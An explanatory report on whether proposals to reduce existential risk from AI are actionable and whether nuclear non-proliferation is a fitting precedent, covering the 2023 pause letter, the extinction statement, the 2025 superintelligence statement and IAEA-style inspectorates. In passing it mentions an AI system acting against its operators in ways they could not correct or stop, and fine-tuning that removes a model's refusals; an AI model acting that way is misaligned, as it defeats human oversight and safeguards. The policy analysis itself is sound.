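# Are proposals to reduce existential risk from AI actionable, and is advanced AI like nuclear weapons?

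## The two arguments and what they rest on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. The concern is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and superintelligence, a possible future AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every cognitive task. Many scientists and company heads think the risk is serious enough for governments to act on. Others consider it speculative, or think the proposed remedies would do more harm than the danger itself. Much of the disagreement is about whether those remedies are actionable and whether nuclear weapons are a good precedent for advanced AI.

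According to the argument about remedies, people who warn of existential risk do not propose anything a government or company could carry out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, made a version of this argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had written that AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan found his interventions vague. They asked whether he would restrict open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download, require approval for each new release, or limit the movement of researchers across borders. They reasoned that if proponents cannot specify the limits, demands for government power will keep growing as AI improves. However,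 Thompson is a commentator who had not set out to draft a policy, so his vagueness is weak evidence about the proposals of people who do.

The argument about precedent concerns nuclear weapons. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* A nuclear analogy is any argument that draws a conclusion about AI from the history, strategy or governance of nuclear technology. Critics say the analogy fails because AI is more useful than the bomb, harder to control and easier to copy. *Today's AI Threat*,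 from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, calls the comparison misleadingly simple. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects it altogether as a basis for policy.

The two arguments are separate but connected. Nuclear control is the best-known evidence that rival states can restrain a dangerous technology, and many AI proposals copy its methods. If the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails, those proposals lose their precedent, and the objection that nobody knows how to carry them out becomes stronger. This would not affect proposals that aren't modeled on nuclear control, such as a national law on reporting AI accidents.

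### What each technology is made from

A nuclear weapon releases its energy through a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus and frees more neutrons, which split further nuclei. Every such weapon needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and neither can be mined directly. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb requires. A state must therefore concentrate that isotope in centrifuges, or run a reactor and extract plutonium from the spent fuel. Few states have had the means to do either on an industrial scale, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*, and outsiders notice fairly easily when reactors, fuel and centrifuges move across borders. Inspectors can also weigh the material and compare the result with the recorded amount.

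Two institutions developed around this bottleneck. The IAEA, founded in 1957, runs "safeguards", the accounting and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) followed in 1968 and came into force in 1970, about 25 years after the first bombs. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, states that had already tested weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the others agreed not to acquire it. In return, the nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and all parties were to cooperate on peaceful uses.

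Developers make a frontier AI model from specialised chips, data and algorithms. They feed text or other data in batches to a network of adjustable numbers. After each batch, an algorithm changes the numbers slightly to bring the network's predictions closer to the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. For text models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the count of adjustable numbers by the count of text fragments, or tokens, and then by six. A model with 500 billion adjustable numbers and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take many thousands of advanced chips weeks or months. The Peace Research Center Prague observes that computing power is the most tangible of the three ingredients and therefore the easiest for a government to control.

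Training a model produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. A company that publishes its weights still has them, as does everyone who downloads them, whereas a state that hands over plutonium has less of it. Klyman and Piliero add that recipients can cheaply remove a model's built-in refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

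### What makes a proposal actionable

An actionable proposal answers six questions:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do, or stop doing?
3. At what threshold does the duty begin?
4. How does anyone check that they comply?
5. What follows a breach?
6. What happens if other companies or states refuse to take part?

This standard is the report's own, and other people might reasonably weigh the questions differently. Critics who call a proposal unactionable often conflate three complaints that are more useful to consider separately.

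A proposal is underspecified when it leaves the questions open. For example, "Governments should monitor large training runs" doesn't specify which governments, how large a run must be, how to monitor it or what the penalty would be. A fuller version might require every company to notify a named ministry thirty days before starting a run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It might also let inspectors check the company's declarations against its chip records, and set the fine for hiding a run at a fixed share of the company's revenue. Even this version would leave the last question open, because a developer could move the work abroad.

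The NPT shows that a working agreement can leave a lot unsettled. It specifies who must act and what they must refrain from. Its threshold is sharp, because any nuclear explosive device counts and only a state that exploded one before 1 January 1967 has the status of a nuclear-weapon state. The IAEA checks compliance. But the treaty sets no penalty for breaches, and the agency's governing board can do little more than report a state to the UN Security Council. The disarmament clause has no timetable, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Röhrlich draws a related lesson from the IAEA's history: states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. So a gap in a proposal counts against it, but the proposer may have left the gap to get signatures.

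A different complaint is that a proposal is infeasible: it answers the questions, but the actors it depends on will not or cannot comply. Narayanan and Kapoor make this complaint about "nonproliferation" for AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By nonproliferation they mean export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight release. They argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, that malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule, and that monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. The restrictions would therefore have to become harsher each year just to remain as effective. Together with their later reply to Thompson, this argument creates a dilemma: a vague restriction gives nobody anything to carry out, and a specific one is unenforceable or oppressive.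 The dilemma holds only if every specific version fails, which has to be shown proposal by proposal. Confident forecasts of infeasibility also have a mixed record. According to Röhrlich, several founders of the nuclear order believed that they could not stop the bomb from spreading.

The most radical complaint is that the evidence does not favour one policy over another. Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can base a probability on a record of similar events, as a car insurer does, or on a trusted model of the process, as astronomers do in part for asteroid impacts. They find neither for extinction by AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI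 by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Track records cannot settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to detect a forecaster whose only fault was never giving a probability below 1%.

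On a plain cost-benefit view, a policy is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* is the fraction of the risk that the policy removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *c* is the policy's cost. If *c* is 1% of *r* × *L*, the policy passes this test at the experts' median estimate of *p* but fails at the forecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that *r* is positive. They argue that restricting AI to a few firms concentrates the market and creates single points of failure. If that effect is large enough, the policy fails the test whatever the value of *p*. They see a general problem for policymakers in this, because open models may help society withstand ordinary misuse but also make a superintelligence harder to contain.

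One reader commenting on the 2024 essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it, and that a prudent policy should do well whether the risk is high or negligible. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* similarly rejects labeling some risks speculative and then giving them a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. But that is a principle about legitimate government, and someone who thinks extinction is likely may weigh it differently without misreading any evidence.

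The complaint also does not apply to every policy. *AI as Normal Technology* lists measures that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. The six questions apply to these measures too. "Develop early warning systems" specifies no agency, threshold or budget, so a modest proposal can be just as underspecified as a drastic one. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government has yet to take concrete action even on transparency and auditing, where both camps agree.

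### How an argument from analogy works

In an argument from analogy, one case has certain features and a certain outcome, so another case with the same features should have the same outcome. This is sound only if those features produced the outcome. Inspectors can check for hidden bomb programmes largely because a bomb requires scarce material that can be counted and that takes large industrial plants to make. Anyone who concludes that inspectors could also check for hidden AI projects has to find features of AI that would make such checks possible. The fact that both technologies might kill a great many people affects whether control is worth having, but doesn't show whether it is possible.

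For the same reason, counting the similarities and differences between AI and nuclear weapons settles little. Klyman and Piliero list ten of each in a table. Among the differences, the fact that AI is becoming much cheaper matters a great deal to an inspector who counts chips, while the fact that it can resemble human intelligence hardly matters.

Most of the dispute over comparing AI to nuclear weapons is about usefulness, control and proliferation. Critics say that AI has uses across most of the economy, so restricting it costs far more than restricting fission, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also say that governments held the bomb from the start, whereas private companies build AI. People who fear loss of control add that an AI system might act against its operators' wishes in a way they could not correct or stop. Critics also say that a dangerous AI capability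 can spread to more holders more easily, because copying a model's weights costs almost nothing while copying a warhead takes a state programme.

Easy copying makes a control regime for AI less likely to work, but it also makes AI more dangerous if left uncontrolled. This difference from nuclear weapons therefore weakens the claim that the methods used to control them would work for AI, but not the case for seeking some way to control it.

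Some of the differences are also less clear-cut than they seem. Klyman and Piliero hold that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, since a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium. They contrast this with AI, where a system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Röhrlich objects that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that drawing one took political, legal and technical negotiation. The two positions are compatible, because the level of uranium enrichment can be measured, but diplomats still had to agree on a limit. It is unclear whether anything measurable about AI tracks danger closely enough to support a similar limit.

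A similar dispute concerns Hiroshima's influence on nuclear governance. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues that nuclear weapons posed a known, quantifiable existential risk from early on, and that deep fear of nuclear war was a key motive for creating the IAEA and the NPT. AI has had no comparable demonstration of its danger. Röhrlich accepts the contrast but calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build and its founders were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers now are about the future of AI.

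### What scholars use the analogy for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, is the fullest survey of this literature. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that paired nuclear keywords with artificial intelligence, then followed up reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that didn't engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular AI applications such as weapons, which left 43. These criteria tilt the sample towards authors who found a nuclear case worth studying, and would probably have excluded a critic who dismissed the comparison in a few pages.

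Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early history of a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that AI developers cannot count on secrecy to gain time for safety work. The second is international security, where writers adapt ideas about deterrence and racing, although most decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. The third is international institutions, where writers often cite the IAEA, usually with heavy reservations. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where writers draw on the agencies that license nuclear power stations and aircraft. Hatz finds these writers the most hopeful about borrowing from such models. "The nuclear analogy" therefore covers several analogies, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

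Her central finding is that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for strategic competition and warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to cement US dominance. It also widens the range of options that people will discuss, because serious statesmen once considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb. In her account, none of these uses requires the close similarity that copying a policy would.

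The finding holds best for the range of options. Officials once debated international ownership of uranium, which shows that such an idea can get a hearing, whatever AI is like. Those early plans failed, though, so the debate gives no reason to expect success. The finding holds less well for vocabulary, because anyone who calls a competition an arms race is already predicting how the rivals will behave. McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that such talk can itself intensify competition.

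Hatz's claim fits only the first of two kinds of warning. An author who says that IAEA methods would fail for AI because software is harder to track than uranium relies only on a difference between the technologies. But if an author says that a plan to lock in one country's lead will fail for AI because the Baruch Plan failed, the argument requires the two cases to be similar, at least in how a rival state sees its position. This is an ordinary argument from analogy based on a single case. Hatz herself reports the caution, from the historical studies she reviews, that history happened only once and offers no direct counterfactual.

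The review makes a good defence of studying nuclear history but leaves open whether anyone can copy a given nuclear institution. A government that models an inspectorate on the IAEA is relying on it to detect cheating, which a richer vocabulary does not ensure. Many writers in Hatz's sample advise against copying any single institution and would combine parts of several. Domestic regulators may be easier to borrow from. A nuclear safety regulator can require an operator to show, before starting a reactor, that certain risks stay below a set level. This does not depend on uranium being scarce, but it does require someone to measure the risk, which is still hard for an AI model whose inner workings remain opaque.

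## Open letters and one-sentence warnings, 2023 to 2025

The three best-known warnings about existential risk from AI are short public texts. The first called for companies to pause for six months, the second proposed no specific action, and the third called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Critics have accused all three of lacking a programme, but this is much truer of some than of others.

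### The request for a six-month pause

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, with independent auditing, that would make new systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter also called for policymakers to develop other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By early May, 27,565 people had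 signed.

The letter answers the first two of the six questions that make a proposal actionable, by saying that AI laboratories must act and that they must stop one kind of training run. The threshold is less clear, since nobody can measure how powerful a model is before it exists. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, suggested training compute as a proxy but gave no number. A rival laboratory could not have looked up GPT-4's training compute either. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* that OpenAI no longer revealed anything about how its products worked.

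The letter calls for a "verifiable" pause but gives no method for verifying it and sets no penalty for breaking it. The proposed moratorium partly addresses laboratories that refuse to pause, but the letter doesn't specify which governments would impose it or what they would do about a laboratory in a country that declined. It also doesn't assign anyone to decide when the protocols are good enough for training to resume.

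The laboratories did not pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute and organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop them, and that company heads were in a "race to the bottom". The institute had anticipated this difficulty. It believed the companies would like to pause but felt they had to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would ease the pressure. However, an open letter gives a company no assurance that the others will stop. Verification and penalties are meant to provide that assurance. The institute could point to smaller effects, such as UNESCO's use of the letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics.

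Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, called a pause unworkable unless governments intervened. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he wrote that he expected their intervention to do even more damage to competition and innovation. In his conversation with LeCun, he listed proposals he would find constructive, including more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research. The letter already asked for auditing and public money for safety research, so Ng rejected its main demand but not everything in it. He also doubted that a pause would achieve much, because he thought human-level AI might be thirty to fifty years away. This objection depends on his forecast, since six months is 1% of fifty years but 10% of five.

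Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) collected other complaints, including one from the investor Daniel Petre, who said there was no way Chinese or Russian developers would stop. The institute answered that six months is too short for others to catch up, but admitted that the governance measures on its list would take longer than that. A pause short enough to keep rivals from catching up would therefore have ended before the new regulators existed.

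The letter cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and research that makes pathogens more dangerous as precedents, rather than nuclear weapons. Its FAQs added the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for carrying them out safely. Ng approved of Asilomar but thought it a poor guide to AI, because a government can order a company to shut down its servers but cannot switch off a virus that has escaped. His argument holds for a model that only its developer runs, but not for an open-weight model, which anyone may have copied.

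People who later debated a pause supplied many of the details missing from the letter. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of one such debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports some agreement on what a successful pause would involve. Governments would ban models above a limit such as GPT-4's training compute and enforce the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips. They would press other countries to comply by refusing to export those chips and by using the usual diplomatic means of enforcing treaties, as with nuclear non-proliferation. The nuclear example addresses states that refuse to pause, the issue on which the letter offered the least detail. The participants still disagreed about whether such a pause could work, whether it would do more good than harm, and when it should begin and end.

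### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, puts extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war and calls reducing the risk "a global priority". More than 300 people initially signed it, Fortune (2023) reported, and the signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement answers none of the six questions. It does not specify who should make the risk a priority or what they should do differently, so the heads of those companies could sign it without changing anything. The centre wanted to open up discussion rather than write a policy. It also wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that both the experts who took the danger seriously and everyone else would find out how many experts did.

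This sentence mentions nuclear war only to show how important AI risk is, which requires little similarity between the two technologies. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. He said that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that future AI systems called for the same level of effort. This is a fair argument for trying, but it is evidence that the effort would succeed only if AI is about as easy to inspect as fissile material.

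CISAC argues that the harm from AI is more like a nuclear winter than a nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and crops would fail in countries that no missile had hit. The damage would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. CISAC sees AI as already causing this kind of disruption, with disinformation creating distrust, social media algorithms increasing polarisation, and mass-produced synthetic media undermining people's shared sense of reality. It also warns that treating AI as a sudden and total threat could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

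If CISAC is right, institutions that can notice and correct gradual damage matter more than a threshold at which development must stop. Unlike nuclear winter, which can be prevented by preventing a nuclear war, the harms on CISAC's list have no single trigger. None of them is existential by itself, and anyone who thinks they add up to an existential risk would have to show how. The one-sentence statement is also compatible with slow harm, because it doesn't mention speed. One of its signatories, the climate scientist Alan Robock, became known for his research on nuclear winter.

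### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

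The statement clearly calls for prohibiting superintelligence, but the threshold for superintelligence is unclear. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's preamble, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at law, mathematics and programming but was poor at running a business might meet the first definition but not the second.

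The signatories also disagree about what they signed. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the institute's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A government that followed Russell would set up a licensing system rather than close projects down, as the Asia Times writer's interpretation would require.

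The conditions for lifting the prohibition are just as vague. No body is responsible for declaring a scientific consensus, and there is no set share of scientists or voters who must agree. In a poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from this that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but his figure seems to include everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people with no opinion. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions.

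| Question | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | AI laboratories, or else governments | No answer | Governments, by implication |
| What must they do? | Stop training for at least six months | No specific action | Prohibit development |
| At what threshold? | "More powerful than GPT-4" | No answer | Superintelligence, with two definitions |
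| How does anyone check? | "Verifiable", with no method | No answer | No answer |
| What follows a breach? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What if others refuse? | A government moratorium | No answer | No answer |

### Whether the details can wait

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued against the 2025 statement in a debate with Tegmark that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He called the idea of a ban, and of superintelligence itself, nebulous. Legislators would have to define superintelligence in a statute, and he expected any definition to cover systems that people would want. For example, he guessed that by about 2030 there would be an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and reasoned better than any lawyer, but did not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. He also argued that researchers would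 have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that, which would give it a monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments.

Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. It would specify the harms society will not accept, and companies would have to persuade independent experts that the risk of those harms was small enough. A regulator would reject any system whose maker could not. He cited nuclear power, where he said a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years before it may start building. Ball observed that this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark seemed to accept the description.

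Such a licensing regime is much more actionable than the statement. It specifies who must act, what they must show, who checks and what happens if they fail, although a national regulator could not bind developers abroad. The reactor example works because engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Ball made a similar point about aircraft, whose makers certify the parts against technical standards, and asked what the equivalent would be for a system as general as AI. He also expected industries threatened by AI to use the regulator to block it, for example by demanding proof that a model will not eliminate jobs. He preferred liability law for most harms, but conceded that a lawsuit cannot remedy extinction and is a poor remedy for damage that exceeds a company's assets.

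Most of the defenders Mowshowitz quotes did not claim that the statement was a policy. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people can first establish that they share a concern and then come up with specific plans. Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, arguing that its supporters were right to call for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

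*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, which supports a similar text, defends ambiguous terms on the practical ground that organisers who change the wording have to go back to everyone who has already signed. It concedes that a single sentence is a poor tool for thinking, and that a ban with no clear procedure for lifting it might last too long. It replies that a ban ends when enough scientists and citizens want it to, and that this one should be at least as hard to overturn as the bans on ozone-damaging gases, human cloning and nuclear proliferation. The ban on nuclear proliferation is an odd model, because the NPT let the states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, whereas a prohibition on superintelligence has to work before anyone has built one.

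Seeking agreement before details is reasonable, provided that the details follow. To some extent they have. Participants in the pause debate discussed thresholds and enforcement, and a 2025 draft treaty sets out how states might halt work on superintelligence. But a signature on a short statement is weak evidence that the signatory will support the detailed version. Ball complained that any such version "would not feel nice to sign". Even small choices of wording can backfire. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence for ever, because his concern was the condition about proving it safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined that the drafters had added that condition to win over people like Ball.

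### Policy without a reliable probability

None of the three texts contains a probability, so *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* does not directly refute them. It does weaken the case for placing AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, because that comparison requires at least a rough idea of the odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives probability *q* to an event scores ln(*q*) if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it does not. Someone who says zero about an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while someone who says 1% when the true chance is one in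 a million usually loses only about 0.01 points. A forecaster who is unsure between very low figures therefore does better to give the higher one.

These are reasons to suspect a bias, but they do not show how large it is, and researchers who own shares in AI companies have a motive to give low estimates. Some researchers also still give high estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Prospect.

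Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that assigning probabilities to rare or unique events is still useful and can inform policy. She discloses that she works for the forecasting platform Metaculus. One use is to find out which decisions depend on the probability. Under the test given earlier, a policy is worth having when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *c*. Suppose the catastrophe would be a loss of one million units, where one unit is the cost of a scheme for reporting AI accidents. This figure and the others below are invented, and the last two columns give *p* × *r* × *L* − *c*.

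| Measure | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Cost (*c*) | Net benefit if *p* is 0.1% | Net benefit if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reporting | 1% | 1 | 9 | 999 |
| Licences for large training runs | 30% | 200 | 100 | 29,800 |
| A worldwide halt | 60% | 5,000 | −4,400 | 55,000 |

Someone who puts *p* at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should both set up the reporting scheme. If they can have only one of the costly measures, the first should choose licences and the second should choose the halt, which becomes the better choice when *p* exceeds 1.6%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median was above that figure and the skilled forecasters' was below it, so with these numbers the two groups would disagree about whether to halt but not about whether to report accidents. Even at 0.1%, the reporting scheme is worth its cost if it removes more than a thousandth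 of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter condition by requiring that a policy help on balance even if the existential risk is negligible. Accident reporting meets this condition only if it also has enough other benefits, such as exposing faulty medical software.

Reversible measures are easier to justify under uncertainty, because a government that can drop one after a year risks only a year of its drawbacks if the danger turns out to be small. The pause letter came close to this, although it asked for "at least" six months, which left the end date open. The 2025 prohibition is harder to defend this way, since it would continue until both scientists and the public supported lifting it.

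Some critics doubt that a halt would reduce the risk. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, that a few AI systems might later gain immense power in a sudden jump, and that development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. If a halt increased the danger overall, *r* would be negative, and a higher estimate of *p* would count against halting.

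### Whether the warnings sped up the race

Ben Landau-Taylor argued in Palladium in 2025 that the warnings have brought about what they were meant to prevent. He says that people who spread the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. He expects governments to react the same way. Once officials believe AI is the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, the United States will develop it for military purposes, as he says it has done with every powerful new technology it took seriously in the past hundred years. Nuclear weapons fit that pattern, so here the nuclear comparison counts against those who give the warnings.

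Landau-Taylor also says that advocates of slower development cannot explain why it would lead to more care, except for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. This is not quite fair, because the pause letter proposed that laboratories use the time to write shared protocols under independent oversight. Landau-Taylor could still reply that nothing would have forced the laboratories to do so.

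The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), though he wants more work on AI safety. He thinks the claim that human-level AI is imminent gave AI companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to see language models as critical to the nation's survival. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the people issuing warnings expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and made no allowance for impulsiveness or bad faith.

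The evidence for these claims is mostly the order of events. Neither Landau-Taylor nor Marcus can show how fast companies and governments would have moved without the warnings. Ng noted in 2023 that ChatGPT was reportedly the fastest-growing consumer application ever, and that growth gave companies ample reason to hurry. Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" behind the government's aggressiveness.

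Mowshowitz, who believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, concedes that the pause letter backfired in a narrower way. He says opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who raises the danger, assuming that such people must have wanted a pause in 2023. He declined to sign the letter but was at first glad that it existed, which he now calls a mistake.

Other critics think the warnings waste attention. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, writes that regulators who plan for a "future fantasy" lose sight of where power lies (quoted in Prospect). Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, partly on the grounds that progress was slowing and general intelligence was remote, a view that has since become harder to defend. Work on existential risk also overlaps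 with work on present harms, since auditing and liability, both proposed in the pause letter, would apply to each.

A more detailed programme would answer the charge of vagueness but not Landau-Taylor's objection, because he is worried about what governments will do once they take the danger seriously. A proposal that answered his objection would have to restrain governments as well as companies. The 2025 statement would in principle prohibit government superintelligence projects too, but it includes no way for other states to detect them.

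## An inspectorate for AI modelled on the IAEA

A ban on superintelligence would need some way for states to detect one another's secret projects, and the usual suggestion is an international inspectorate like the IAEA. The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days after Altman's Senate testimony. In it, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need such an agency eventually, with authority over any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as training compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict how widely a company deployed a system, and set security requirements for it.

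The three founders thought tracking computing power and energy use would help make the idea workable. Companies would start by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it. There would be no licences or audits below the threshold. But the founders gave no figure for the threshold and did not specify the safety standards or who would write them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the IAEA has less need to write its own rules because it checks promises that states have already made in the NPT. OpenAI proposed an agency without a treaty. Its proposal's closest thing to a commitment is the idea that leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, but there is no agreed unit for measuring that growth.

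The proposed body would also be more powerful than the IAEA, which can report that plutonium is missing but cannot order a state to close a reactor. The IAEA inspects relatively little in the countries with the largest arsenals, because the NPT requires full safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. The leading AI companies are in two of those five, the United States and China, so an AI inspectorate would have to start with countries that have accepted only voluntary inspections from the IAEA.

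### Later endorsements

Altman has returned to the idea several times, with varying emphasis. In February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI policy and respond quickly to changing circumstances, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). In June he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported. In July he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and share the technology with countries and companies that followed the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

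In October The Information reported on a meeting at which Altman described three possible futures to his staff. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, lists them as an agency like the IAEA, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He leaned towards the agency and rejected the single company. He also said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. This is consistent with wanting inspections, which would let companies slow down together, but it makes the voluntary first step OpenAI suggested in 2023 less likely to achieve much.

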